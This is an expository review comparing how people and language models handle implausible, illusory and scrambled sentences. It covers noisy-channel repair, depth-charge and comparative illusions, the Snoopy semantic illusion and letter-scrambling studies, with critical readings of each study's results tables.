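The difference-in-differences measure can rule out confusion that affects all sentences equally as the reason the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew. Suppose solving the sums makes a model lose track of a fifth of all sentences and guess the answers. If it scored 98% on plausible sentences and 94% on implausible ones without the sums, it would score 88.4% and 85.2% with them. The gap would shrink from 4 points to 3.2.

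But a model might lose track of implausible sentences more often, because it can't use its expectations to pick the words out from among the numbers and put them back together. If the model guessed on a fifth of the implausible sentences and none of the plausible ones, it would score 98% on the plausible sentences and 85.2% on the implausible ones, a gap of 12.8 points even though it repaired nothing.

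Splitting the results by correct answer, as in the second section, already makes repair doubtful in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3. It doesn't distinguish repair from guessing in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, because both produce mistakes on questions about the literal event and on questions about the plausible one.

Comparing a model's answers to two questions about the same sentence could distinguish repair from guessing. A model that repairs the sentence denies the literal event and affirms the plausible one, while a model that guesses gives all four combinations of answers about equally often. The GELP dataset includes both questions for each sentence, and Emura and Sugawara have published their results, so other researchers could make this comparison without running the models again.

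The mistakes were concentrated in sentences whose content words suggest a plausible event, which is the best evidence against random guessing. Emura and Sugawara looked at implausible items that a model answered correctly in the other two conditions but got wrong while solving sums. In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, these were most common for sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift" and "The uncle bought the nephew for the toy". GPT-4o also often failed on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the function words, these sentences leave "chef send friend gift", "uncle buy nephew toy" and "bartender blend cocktail", all of which suggest plausible events. The active version of the last sentence leaves "cocktail blend bartender", which doesn't.

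This pattern suggests that plausibility influenced the answers, but it looks more like good-enough processing than an inference about errors. The passive needs two edits to become plausible, and people seldom repair passives when they answer yes/no questions. Emura and Sugawara call the shift "rational inference", although they say they are describing behaviour and take no position on the mechanism.

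### What else the sums changed

When the models had to solve the sums, the prompt also told them to prioritize the arithmetic over the question about the sentence. It made them write out the sums before answering, which put more text between the sentence and the answer. Either difference might make a model do worse, even without the arithmetic. To test the effect of the extra text, a researcher could supply the solutions and have the model copy them out before answering. If the gap grew just as much, the cause would be the extra text rather than the arithmetic.

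The prompts also taught the models to read absurd sentences literally. One of the four worked examples described a refrigerator painting a carpenter and gave "yes" as the correct answer to whether the refrigerator had painted the carpenter. This makes it hard to interpret the models' mistakes as reasonable guesses about what a writer meant.

It's also uncertain whether arithmetic uses up a limited resource in a model as it does in a person. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether or not the text contains a sum. Emura and Sugawara mention proposals that attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, works somewhat like human working memory. If so, numbers and written-out sums would compete with the words of the sentence for attention. But they didn't measure attention, and they can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved differently.

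The 80% accuracy limit described in the third section also narrows the conclusion, because it excludes any construction that a model often repairs. It removed DO sentences for all seven models, so the experiment has no results for the construction that people repair most readily. The experiment can show whether arithmetic disrupts literal reading of constructions that a model normally reads literally, but not whether it increases repair of constructions that the model already often repairs.

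### Fourteen people doing sums

Emura and Sugawara also ran the experiment on people, using only the easiest sums. They recruited 33 native English speakers with university degrees and kept the data from 14.

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sums | 95% | 92% | 2.5 points |
| Sums ignored | 88% | 84% | 3.5 points |
| Sums solved | 82% | 75% | 6.4 points |

The gap was 2.9 points larger when people solved the sums than when they ignored them, and 3.9 points larger than when there were no sums. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

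These differences are too small to mean much with so few people. Emura and Sugawara didn't test them for significance because of the sample size. Each person completed 65 trials, so each of the six percentages is based on at most about 150 answers, and fewer after the exclusions. Even with 150 answers per percentage, and even if all people and sentences behaved alike, the standard error of the 2.9-point difference would be about 6 points. The true difference could easily be zero or several times as large as the one observed.

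The selection of participants may also have hidden repairs. People had to meet the same accuracy requirements as the models, including at least 70% on implausible sentences without sums, so anyone who regularly repaired such sentences was likely to fail. The screening also removed four of the eight constructions from the human analysis, including both kinds of DO sentence. The comparison therefore mostly involves people who read literally, answering questions about sentences they usually take literally. Evidence that load makes people rely more on plausibility has to come from studies like that of Ayasse and colleagues.

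### The benefit of a foreign accent

Listeners also repair more when they have reason to expect mistakes from the speaker. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, recorded the implausible sentences from the 2013 study with and without a strong foreign accent. One speaker was an Israeli who could speak near-native English, and the other was a Canadian actor who put on a Hindi accent. Since each speaker recorded both versions, differences between the two voices couldn't explain the effect of accent. The first three experiments included 840 American listeners, who were told to answer according to what they thought the speaker intended.

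The accent made listeners repair more of the "gave" sentences and more of the sentences about the businessman and the tax law. Across these constructions, the repair rate ranged from 12.9% for sentences such as "The tax law benefited from the businessman" without an accent to 64.2% for double-object sentences with one. The accent made no reliable difference for actives and passives such as "The ball kicked the girl". If listeners had just stopped paying attention to the grammar of accented speech, they should have repaired these more often too. The results fit the noisy-channel account better, because under that account a higher error rate increases repairs most where a single error would explain the sentence.

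The listeners might have misheard the accented sentences. To check, Gibson and colleagues had another 480 people write down what they heard. After the researchers removed a few unclear recordings, transcribers added or left out a function word in 5.9% of accented DO sentences and 3.4% of unaccented ones. For the other constructions, the rate was below 2%. Mishearing can't account for a repair rate of 64.2%, and the result is better evidence for inference than most written experiments provide.

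FORRT's *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2026. The replication found the effect again for second-language speakers and also found it for speakers with language disorders.

Hearing someone's accent can affect how people interpret sentences they later read. Gibson and colleagues describe a 1994 German experiment in which participants read sentences after receiving instructions from either a native German speaker or an English speaker with an accent. The sentences put the object before the verb and the subject after it, an order that is possible but uncommon in German. Participants instructed by the English speaker more often took the first noun as the subject. Everyone read the same text, so the difference probably came from what readers expected of the person who gave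 the instructions. The experiment concerned the prior for word order, not the plausibility of the event.

### A model of the conversational partner

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, published in September, add the speaker to the noisy-channel rule. They describe what a listener believes about a speaker using three parameters. Identity (Π) covers things like age, gender and dialect, which affect what the speaker is likely to say and how. Fidelity (Φ) is how reliably the speaker's words match the intended message. Knowledge (Λ) is how well the speaker's messages are likely to fit what a knowledgeable person would say about the world. With m for the message and u for the utterance, the rule becomes:

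P(m | u; Π, Φ, Λ) ∝ P(u | m; Π, Φ) × P(m; Π, Λ)

Fidelity therefore affects the noise model, knowledge affects the prior, and identity affects both. The distinction matters because low fidelity and low knowledge can have opposite effects on repair. In the first section's invented example, the plausible candle sentence was 500 times as likely as the absurd one, and writers dropped "to" once in 100 sentences, giving odds of 5 to 1 for repair (83%). Suppose a non-native adult drops "to" once in 25 sentences but is just as unlikely to say something absurd. The odds rise to 20 to 1 (95%). A young child might drop "to" just as often but also say absurd things on purpose, so that the plausible meaning is only 50 times as likely. The odds are then 2 to 1 (67%), lower than for the original adult writer. Whether a listener should repair a child's sentences more or less often than an adult's depends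 on how often the listener believes the child drops words and how often the listener believes the child means something absurd.

Human evidence on this point is missing, since none of the studies that Wu and Cai review compares implausible remarks in a child's voice with the same remarks in an adult's. Listeners do expect different things from different speakers. An adult voice saying "I cannot sleep without my teddy bear in my arms" produces a brain response like the one to nonsense. That response shows surprise, but it doesn't show whether listeners repair the sentence.

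People also learn which kinds of errors to expect. In a 2018 experiment by Ryskin and colleagues, which Wu and Cai review, participants corrected what they believed were transcripts of someone's speech. Those who had seen many exchanged words were more likely to change "The oven cleaned the grandmother" to "The grandmother cleaned the oven" than those who had seen a mixture of errors. A single overall error rate can't explain this difference. The result may depend on the task, though, because Bader and Meng found that people exchange nouns far more readily when correcting sentences than when answering questions.

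The brain recordings are harder to reconcile with the accent results. Dutch listeners showed a P600 when a native speaker used the wrong article, but not reliably when a Turkish-accented speaker made the same mistake. If the P600 accompanies correction, listeners seem to correct foreign speakers less, while the answers in the accent study suggest that they correct them more. The results may differ because a wrong article leaves the meaning clear, so listeners who expect such mistakes can ignore it, whereas the candle sentence makes them choose between two meanings.

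Lev-Ari (2015) complicates the link between load and plausibility. In that study, people followed spoken instructions to click on pictures, most of them imaginary creatures. When told to click on the "ferry", which sounds like "fairy" in the local dialect, listeners clicked on a mermaid more often for a non-native speaker than for a native one. Listeners with good working memory shifted their gaze towards the mermaid most strongly. Relying on expectations is therefore not always a shortcut for people short of mental resources, and sometimes seems to take effort. This weakens Emura and Sugawara's broader claim that human-like understanding fundamentally comes from limited resources.

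### Telling a model who wrote the sentence

A limited search found no published test of whether language models repair sentences more or less often when given evidence that a text is full of errors, or that its writer is a child or a non-native speaker. The closest result is from Emura and Sugawara, who found that models were less accurate when sentences contained numbers they could ignore, but the models' mistakes didn't look like repairs.

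A researcher could easily run such a test by putting a sentence about the writer, such as "This was written by an adult who is learning English", before the candle sentence and asking about both the literal and the plausible event. To match people, the model should repair more DO and PO sentences than it does without the description, but hardly any more sentences like "The ball kicked the girl". If the repair rate rose equally for all of them, the model would probably be treating the description as a request to correct the text. A direct warning that the text contains errors would make this more likely, because it strongly implies that something needs correcting. Putting mistakes in the surrounding sentences would better test whether the model estimates an error rate for itself, and would be closer to what the human readers saw in 2013.

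## Errors that readers do not notice

On a second look, readers can usually see the problem in the sentences discussed so far, such as one saying that a mother gave a candle a daughter. Language illusions are much harder to notice. These are defective sentences that people tend to accept or understand as if they were sound, often repairing them without realising it. A model that resembled human readers would make the same mistakes, so a very high score on these sentences is evidence that the model differs from them.

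### What the head-injury sentence says

The best-known example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which Wason and Reich discussed in 1979. Nearly everyone takes it to mean that we shouldn't ignore any head injury, however trivial. Its literal meaning is the opposite, that we should ignore every head injury, however trivial.

| Step | No missile is too small to be banned. | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. |
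|---|---|---|
| Work out the phrase with "too" | so small that we can't ban it | so trivial that we can't ignore it |
| Add "no" | No missile is that small. | No head injury is that trivial. |
| Literal reading | We can ban every missile, however small. | We can ignore every head injury, however trivial. |
| Usual interpretation | The same | We shouldn't ignore any head injury, however trivial. |

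"Too small to be banned" makes sense because a missile might escape a ban by being small, but "too trivial to be ignored" doesn't, because triviality is a reason to ignore an injury. The reader also has to combine "no", the hidden negative in "too" and the negative idea in "ignore", and can easily lose track of the negatives. These are called depth-charge sentences.

A one-word change to "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" gives the meaning that people think they have read. The change can be replacing "ignored" with "treated" or adding "not" before "be ignored". The noisy-channel rule therefore predicts frequent repair, because the plausible meaning has a very high prior and a small error by the writer would explain the sentence.

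### How people and 31 models answered

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal and colleagues, October 2025) tested seven sentence structures, one of which was the depth-charge sentence, with 40 examples. The question after the head-injury sentence was "Can you ignore head injuries?", and the literal answer was "yes". Ten people answered the question for each sentence, and each person saw only one test sentence.

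On a yes/no question, people gave the literal answer only 28% of the time. Readers who guessed would be right about half the time, and 400 guesses would almost never produce a score below 42%. Many readers must therefore have favoured the same wrong answer, which is stronger evidence of a shared misreading than a score near 50% would be.

The 72% of readers who gave the nonliteral answer may not all have repaired the sentence. If every literal answer was a lucky guess, 56% of readers were guessing and 44% consistently chose the nonliteral answer. If nobody guessed, 72% did. The true repair rate is probably between 44% and 72%.

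The time limit makes the 28% score a little harder to interpret. People saw the sentence one word at a time, each for 400 milliseconds followed by a 100-millisecond blank. The nine-word head-injury sentence took about four and a half seconds, and readers couldn't go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a missed deadline counted as a wrong answer. But guessing alone would produce that score only if 44% of the readers had run out of time.

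A reader could also answer "no" from general knowledge about head injuries, without using the sentence. The study's comparison sentences, such as "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", help with this problem. This plain version has an equally absurd meaning, the same question and the same correct answer, but fewer negatives. A reader who answers "yes" to it is willing to accept an absurd statement when the wording is clear. People did better on the plain versions than on the depth-charge sentences.

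The table gives scores for ten of the models. The last column covers sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", followed by "Did the barber climb the mountain?" The correct answer to these questions is "no", so the column helps detect a model that answers "yes" to every question.

| Model | Depth-charge sentence | Plain version | Banker and barber |
|---|---|---|---|
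| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 49% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Instruct (September 2024) | 43% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Instruct (September 2024) | 33% | 34% | 69% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 32% | 78% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (September 2024) | 80% | 74% | 35% |
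| Qwen3-0.6B (April 2025) | 51% | 51% | 52% |

GPT-4o and Llama-11B-Instruct both score close to the human 28%, but only GPT-4o's pattern of errors resembles that of human readers. It scored 78% on the plain versions, so it could usually accept an absurd statement and went wrong mainly when a sentence had several negatives. Llama-11B-Instruct scored about a third on both versions, so the wording that misleads people made little difference to its score. It may have repaired both kinds of sentence or answered from general information about head injuries.

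Among the models near 50%, the same columns help distinguish guessing from more systematic errors. Qwen3-0.6B scored about half on everything, as random guessing would. General confusion can't explain o3-mini's 49%, because the model answered 91% of the plain questions and all the banker questions correctly. It must have misread many of the depth-charge sentences, or at least lost track of them.

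A high score can also be misleading. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, seems to match GPT-5 on the depth-charge sentences. But it scored only 35% where the correct answer was "no", which suggests that it usually answers "yes". GPT-5 got all of those right, so its 83% on the depth-charge sentences is better evidence of literal reading.

GPT-5 therefore differs from people by reading too literally, as some of the later models in the dative section also seem to do. It still shows a weak form of the human effect, scoring 11 points lower on the depth-charge sentences than on the plain versions. Every OpenAI model in the study scored lower on the depth-charge sentences, but most did equally well on the banker sentences with and without the difficulty.

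Some of the 40 items are poor tests of repair. "No dream is too ambitious to be dropped" literally means that people can drop any dream, however ambitious. That is a reasonable claim, so a reader has little cause to repair the sentence. Scores for each sentence would show whether GPT-5's literal answers were concentrated in items like this.

### More reasoning, little change

Reasoning might help models with a sentence that needs several logical steps. OpenAI doesn't let users switch reasoning off in GPT-5, o3, o3-mini or o4-mini, so the table gives their results with reasoning effort set to low. Amouyal and colleagues also ran these models with reasoning effort set to high.

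With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost 1 point on the depth-charge sentences, o4-mini lost 2, o3-mini gained 2 and o3 gained 8. The high-effort test used each sentence only once, so one sentence was worth 2.5 points, and only o3's score changed by more than that. High effort raised GPT-5's scores on the four kinds of garden-path sentence by 29 to 55 points. Longer reasoning evidently helped GPT-5 recover from a misleading beginning, but did not help it resolve the depth-charge sentences it still got wrong.

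Open models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can turn their reasoning off completely. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 52% to 71% on the depth-charge sentences and improved or stayed level on every other structure. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 51% to 92% on the depth-charge sentences but fell by 27 to 51 points on each of the other six structures. Since "yes" was correct for the depth-charge question and "no" for most of the others, reasoning probably just made the smaller model answer "yes" more often.

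As in the garden-path study, the models' prompts contained the whole sentence and worked examples, while people had only two practice items. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models do better than people on depth-charge sentences because they can hold more in working memory and reason more logically, but they haven't tested this. Haste alone probably doesn't explain the human illusion, because earlier studies found it strong and reliable, unlike another illusion that appears only under time pressure or when people read word by word.

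### Three illusions measured by probability

That contrast comes from Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, an early attempt to find language illusions in models. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3, all now outdated. They compared only the probabilities the models gave to sentences and did not ask the models any questions about meaning.

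Their three illusions were depth-charge sentences, comparative illusions such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", and sentences with a misplaced "ever", such as "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". English allows "ever" here only if a negative such as "no" applies to the main clause. The "no" in this sentence applies only inside the relative clause about the villagers, but hurried readers may accept it as enough.

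Zhang and colleagues used two measures. One was the surprisal of a critical word, such as "ignored" or "ever". The other was perplexity, which covers the whole sentence:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per word)

An average surprisal of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model was as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A model counted as tricked if the illusion sentence had lower surprisal than a plainly bad one. For the head-injury sentence, the bad one was "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored".

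| Illusion | Models tricked, by perplexity | Models tricked, by surprisal at the critical word |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | BERT, RoBERTa | None |
| Depth-charge | None | RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| Misplaced "ever" | None | All four |

No model showed all three illusions on the same measure. The models were most susceptible to the misplaced "ever", and some were susceptible to it even where people aren't, as when "never" or "didn't" replaced "no". Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are more susceptible to illusions about grammatical structure than to illusions about meaning.

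A model that isn't misled by a sentence may still have failed to understand it. "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored" has the sensible meaning if one works through the negatives, but the models scored sentences of this type as less acceptable than their implausible counterparts. They neither behaved like people nor reliably followed the literal meaning. At about the same time, Dario Paape, whose experiments across model sizes are discussed in the section on explanations, took a more favourable view of models' grasp of literal meaning.

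Low surprisal at "ignored", like other probability measures, doesn't show how the model interpreted the sentence. Linguists have also quoted the head-injury sentence for decades, so it may appear in the training data often enough for a model to predict its last word. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies ask models for paraphrases.

### A comparison with nothing to compare

Comparative illusions have no sensible literal meaning, whereas depth-charge sentences have a clear one that people get wrong. "More students have been to Russia than I have" begins by comparing numbers of people, so the part after "than" has to supply another number of people, but "I have" doesn't. The problem becomes obvious once we fill in the missing words: "More students have been to Russia than I have been to Russia."

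Wrong answers therefore can't serve as a measure of repair, and researchers usually ask how acceptable the sentence is. *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans* (Cong and Rayz, Cognitive Science Society conference, 2025) compared acceptability ratings with surprisal for sentences such as "More Brazilians made sandwiches than…" with three different endings. "Americans did" makes a coherent sentence, while "the Americans did" and "the American did" create illusions.

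GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences from 1 to 7. Cong and Rayz estimated the human averages from graphs in an earlier study by Kelley. They measured surprisal in seven other models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found the same general order across them.

| Ending | People, approximate rating | GPT-4o-mini, rating | Surprisal at "did" in the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| than Americans did | 6.5 | 5.55 | Middle |
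| than the Americans did | 5.5 | 5.50 | Lowest |
| than the American did | 4.5 | 5.10 | Highest |

GPT-4o-mini ranked the three endings in the same order as people did. But it rated only 20 sentences with each ending, so the 0.05 difference between its average ratings for the sound sentences and those with "the Americans" amounts to one extra point on one sentence. The model did not clearly distinguish these two groups, whereas people rated them about a full point apart. The remaining similarity to people is that the model rated sentences with "the American" somewhat lower.

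Surprisal gave a different order, with "did" least surprising after "the Americans". Cong and Rayz take this to mean that the illusion affected the models so strongly that nonsense had lower surprisal than sense. A simpler explanation is that surprisal at "did" depends mostly on how likely "did" is after the words just before it. A sentence can easily stop at "than Americans", which makes "did" less expected there. The average surprisal of the whole sentence didn't reliably separate any of the three endings. The ratings and surprisals may also disagree because GPT-4o-mini supplied all the ratings and other models supplied the surprisals.

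Replacing nouns with invented words such as "vun" and "kad" lowered all of GPT-4o-mini's ratings but did not change their order. The model's judgements therefore depended on both familiar words and the form of the comparison.

### Who made fewer sandwiches?

Cong and Rayz also tested interpretation by asking 24 people and GPT-4o-mini "Who made fewer sandwiches?" with four possible answers: "Americans", "The Americans", "The American" and "None of the above". Both the people and the model usually chose the words just before "did".

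| Ending | Answer that repeats the sentence | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| than Americans did | Americans | 76% | 75% |
| than the Americans did | The Americans | 91% | 89% |
| than the American did | The American | 93% | 75% |

Cong and Rayz conclude that people and the model both rely on good-enough processing. They reason that a reader who repaired the sentence would turn it into the sensible version and so answer "Americans", whichever ending it had.

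That reasoning leaves out another repair. A reader may take the sentence to mean that Brazilians made sandwiches more often than the Americans did, in which case "The Americans" is the right answer. Someone who merely copied the nearest noun would give the same answer, so the close match between people and GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence about whether either made a repair. An open question about what the sentence means would have been more informative.

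### Using models to predict the human illusion

In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (November 2025) asked people directly to repair sentences. Their study is about human readers. It uses language models as measuring tools and doesn't test how the models understand the sentences.

The study tried to explain why some comparative illusions are stronger than others. In the first experiment, 494 people rated how natural the sentences were. They found "More students have been to Russia than I have" as natural as its coherent counterpart, "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". Ratings were slightly lower when the first sentence ended in "than we have", lower still for "than the teachers have", and lowest for "than the teacher has".

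In the second experiment, 199 people corrected such sentences with as few changes as possible. About 83% of the 5,970 corrections made sense. At least half of the corrections for each ending made the sentence compare how often something happened, usually by moving one word, as in "Students have been to Russia more than I have." The next most common type compared numbers of people, as in "More students than teachers have been to Russia." Some participants changed nothing, especially when the sentence ended in "I have" or "we have", which suggests that they saw no error.

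Zhang and colleagues then put the two experiments together with a version of the noisy-channel rule. For each sensible correction, they calculated

score = P(correction) × e^(−number of edits) ÷ P(illusion sentence)

P is the probability that a language model gives to a sentence, and each extra edit divides the score by e, about 2.72. An edit could add, remove or replace a word, and some swaps also counted as one edit. P(correction) serves as the prior, and the term with e is a simple noise model in which larger errors are less likely.

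Suppose, with invented figures, that the model assigns "Students have been to Russia more than I have" 20 times the probability of the illusion sentence. The correction needs two edits, one to remove "more" from the beginning and one to add it later. Its score is 20 × e^(−2), or about 2.7. An equally probable correction that needed four edits would score about 0.37. Only the differences between scores matter, because a score can exceed 1 and so isn't a real probability.

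People rated sentences as more natural when the possible corrections had higher average scores. This remained true after the researchers controlled for the probability of the illusion sentence, its position in the list and the rating of its sensible counterpart. They found the same result with both GPT-2 Small and OPT, a model about ten times as large. The average over all sensible corrections predicted the ratings better than the single highest score did. Readers may therefore keep several meanings in mind, or different readers may settle on different ones.

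The result supports the noisy-channel account of human reading because the rule predicted fine differences between sentences that careless reading in general does not predict. But the noise model is crude, because it treats dropped and added words alike, while readers in the 2013 experiments treated them differently. It also gave the highest scores to adding a second "more", as in "More novelists have loved alcohol more than the movie stars have", a correction that people seldom made.

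The corrections may not fully reflect how people ordinarily read, as was the case with Bader and Meng's. Participants knew that every sentence needed correcting, and the instructions reminded them that "more" can refer to how often something happens or to how many people do it.

The researchers used GPT-2 and OPT only to calculate the probability of each sentence. Their method assumes that these models are not fooled the way people are, because the models must give the defective sentence a suitably low probability. The researchers support this assumption for GPT-2 by citing the 2023 study of three illusions.

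People sometimes repair a sentence and also notice its error. In an experiment by Paape that Zhang and colleagues review, most participants said they understood comparative illusions, and some of them also marked the sentences as incorrect. In the rating experiment, participants rated the sentences as slightly less natural as they saw more of them, perhaps because practice made the defect easier to spot. Researchers testing models would therefore need to ask separately what a sentence means and whether anything is wrong with it.

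### Snoopy the cat

Researchers have asked models to report errors in a related illusion, in which one word is wrong. An example is "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?" Snoopy is a dog, but many people answer "Peanuts" without noticing the error. They notice it more often when the wrong word is further in meaning from the right one, for example when "cat" is replaced with "mouse".

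Cai and colleagues included this semantic illusion among the 12 experiments described in the dative section. They used questions from a human study by Hannon and Daneman and told the models to answer each question, or to say "wrong" if they detected an error. The instructions gave an example of an error. The table shows how often the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and Vicuna reported an error.

| Word in the question | ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B |
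|---|---|---|
| Correct ("dog") | 0% | 0.2% |
| Wrong but close ("cat") | 13% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and more distant ("mouse") | 17% | 1.7% |

ChatGPT missed 87% of the close errors and 83% of the distant ones. Like people, it missed close errors more often, but its miss rates were far higher than theirs. Cai and colleagues plot the human results beside the models' and conclude that both models detected "far fewer errors than humans do".

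The difference between close and distant errors is also weak evidence. It was statistically significant in the full set (p = 0.036), but not after Cai and colleagues removed the items that earlier papers had used as examples. ChatGPT's preference for repairing DO sentences was almost unchanged after the same removal. The published examples may have produced the difference between close and distant errors, or a four-point gap may just be hard to detect with fewer items.

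Vicuna's results are even harder to interpret. Its average rate was slightly higher for close errors, but the statistical test showed significantly more reports for distant ones. There were so few reports in total that a handful of questions can shift the average and the test result in opposite directions.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the models overlook errors because the surrounding words change how they represent the wrong one. In a question about Snoopy and Charles Schulz, the representation of "cat" may come to resemble what the model predicts from the context, so the model could fail to detect the error. But the question is also easy to answer without "cat", since "Snoopy", "Charles Schulz" and "comic strip" are enough to identify *Peanuts*. A chatbot trained to be helpful may answer even if it could have pointed out the mistake.

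Two questions would help to separate these explanations. After the model answers "Peanuts", the researcher could ask what kind of animal Snoopy was in the original question, and what kind he really is. A model that answers "a cat" and then "a dog" has the information it needs to find the error, so it failed either to compare the two or to report the result. A model that answers "a dog" both times has replaced the wrong word with the right one, which is much closer to what people do when they repair a sentence without noticing.

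## Scrambled and misspelled sentences

Readers can see at once that "The boy cuold not slove the probelm" contains errors. "Cuold" isn't an English word, so the sentence has no complete literal reading, and the reader has to work out which words the writer meant. The candle sentence contains only correctly spelled words in a grammatical order, so its reader can also conclude that the writer made no error and meant something odd. Under the noisy-channel rule, an error is practically certain in the misspelled sentence, but the reader of the candle sentence has to judge how likely one is.

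A system can therefore restore misspelled words very well without ever repairing an implausible sentence. A simple spellchecker would correct "cuold" but leave the candle sentence unchanged. Most tests with scrambled text also start from ordinary sentences, in which the letters and the reader's expectations support the same reading, such as "could not solve the problem". To find out which a model follows, a researcher has to scramble or misspell words in a sentence that was already implausible.

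### What jumbled letters cost readers

A popular internet text claims that the order of the letters inside a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The Cambridge University research it cites never took place, but people can read many words scrambled this way, an ability now often called typoglycemia. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much scrambling hinders reading by tracking the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences, with neighbouring letters swapped in about 40% of the words.

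| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | could, solve, problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | cuold, slove, probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | coudl, sloev, problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | oculd, oslve, rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

Rayner and colleagues' paper reports a 12% slowdown for letter swaps inside the word, but its reading speeds work out to 11%. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, although half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. Rayner and colleagues think the true slowdowns are larger, because most of the words in their sentences were intact.

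Wrong letters slow readers far more than swapped ones. In a 1975 study that Rayner and colleagues review, reading time doubled when "problem" became "pncblem", where the wrong letters look like the right ones, and tripled when it became "prkylem". The choice of letters should matter much less if context were enough to identify a word, so readers evidently need most of the right letters, even if they are in the wrong order.

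Random scrambling does not closely resemble real misspelling. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates typing mistakes more realistically, for example by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. It places more of them towards the middle or end of a word, because earlier research found errors there more often. Real typing mistakes therefore tend not to affect the first letters, where errors disrupt reading most.

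### GPT-4 and fully scrambled words

In 2023, GPT-4 could restore text that most people would struggle to read. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled 418 sentences from news stories published between March and August of that year, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. The mildest version kept the first and last letters of each word in place, and another kept only the first. The harshest shuffled all the letters in each word, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs".

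The researchers asked each model for the original sentence and counted the single-letter edits that still separated its answer from the original:

recovery rate = 1 − (edits from the answer to the original ÷ edits from the scrambled sentence to the original)

GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% in all three versions. GPT-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003, Falcon-180B and Llama-2-70B came fairly close in the mildest version but did much worse in the harshest. GPT-4 could also use scrambled text to answer questions. When every word of a passage was fully scrambled, it kept 87.8% of the advantage that the readable passage gave it over a passage of random letters.

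Like people, the weaker models had more trouble with words when the first letter moved. But moving it also meant scrambling more letters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first letter. Cao and colleagues tested no people, but swapping just two letters at the beginning of some words slowed Rayner's students by over a third, so GPT-4's near-perfect score on the harshest version seems to set it apart from human readers.

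Later work extends the finding to other models. In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on five datasets with more than 20 kinds of scrambling, and found that scrambling slightly lowered accuracy and increased token use. They also compared the models with people on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. BoolQ tests whether a reader can answer the questions, not whether the reader can recover each word. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that many models still do reasonably well when nearly every word is scrambled and people can hardly read the text.

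### Tokens instead of letters

A person who reads "probelm" sees all seven letters of "problem", five of them in their usual places. A language model receives tokens instead of letters. It may receive "problem" as a single token and "probelm" as pieces such as "pro", "bel" and "m". Each token is a number, and the numbers don't show that the two words share their letters.

A model has to learn how its tokens are spelled from the training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 99.8% and GPT-4 scored 99.9% on a spelling test of 1,000 one-token words. Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may cope with broken tokens because of its size or because it was trained on text full of errors, but they couldn't examine the model to find out.

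*Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tracked scrambled words through three open Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers chose words of at least ten letters that normally form one token, such as "relationship", which became "relatinioshp". A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, they compared the hidden state (a list of numbers) at the last piece of the scrambled word with the hidden state of the intact word. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

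In the earliest layers, the models' representations of the scrambled word and the original were unrelated. By the last layer, their similarity was almost 1 if a quarter of the inner letters had moved, but only about 0.5 if all of them had. Replacing the other words in the sentence with underscores made hardly any difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the form of the word, while people turn to context when the form isn't enough.

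That contrast is less secure than it sounds, because the human evidence comes from earlier literature, not from people reading the same words. Long words also favour form over context, which has little to add when hardly any other English word has the letters of "relationship". These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a scrambled word can't reflect the words after it, whereas a reader can finish the sentence and come back.

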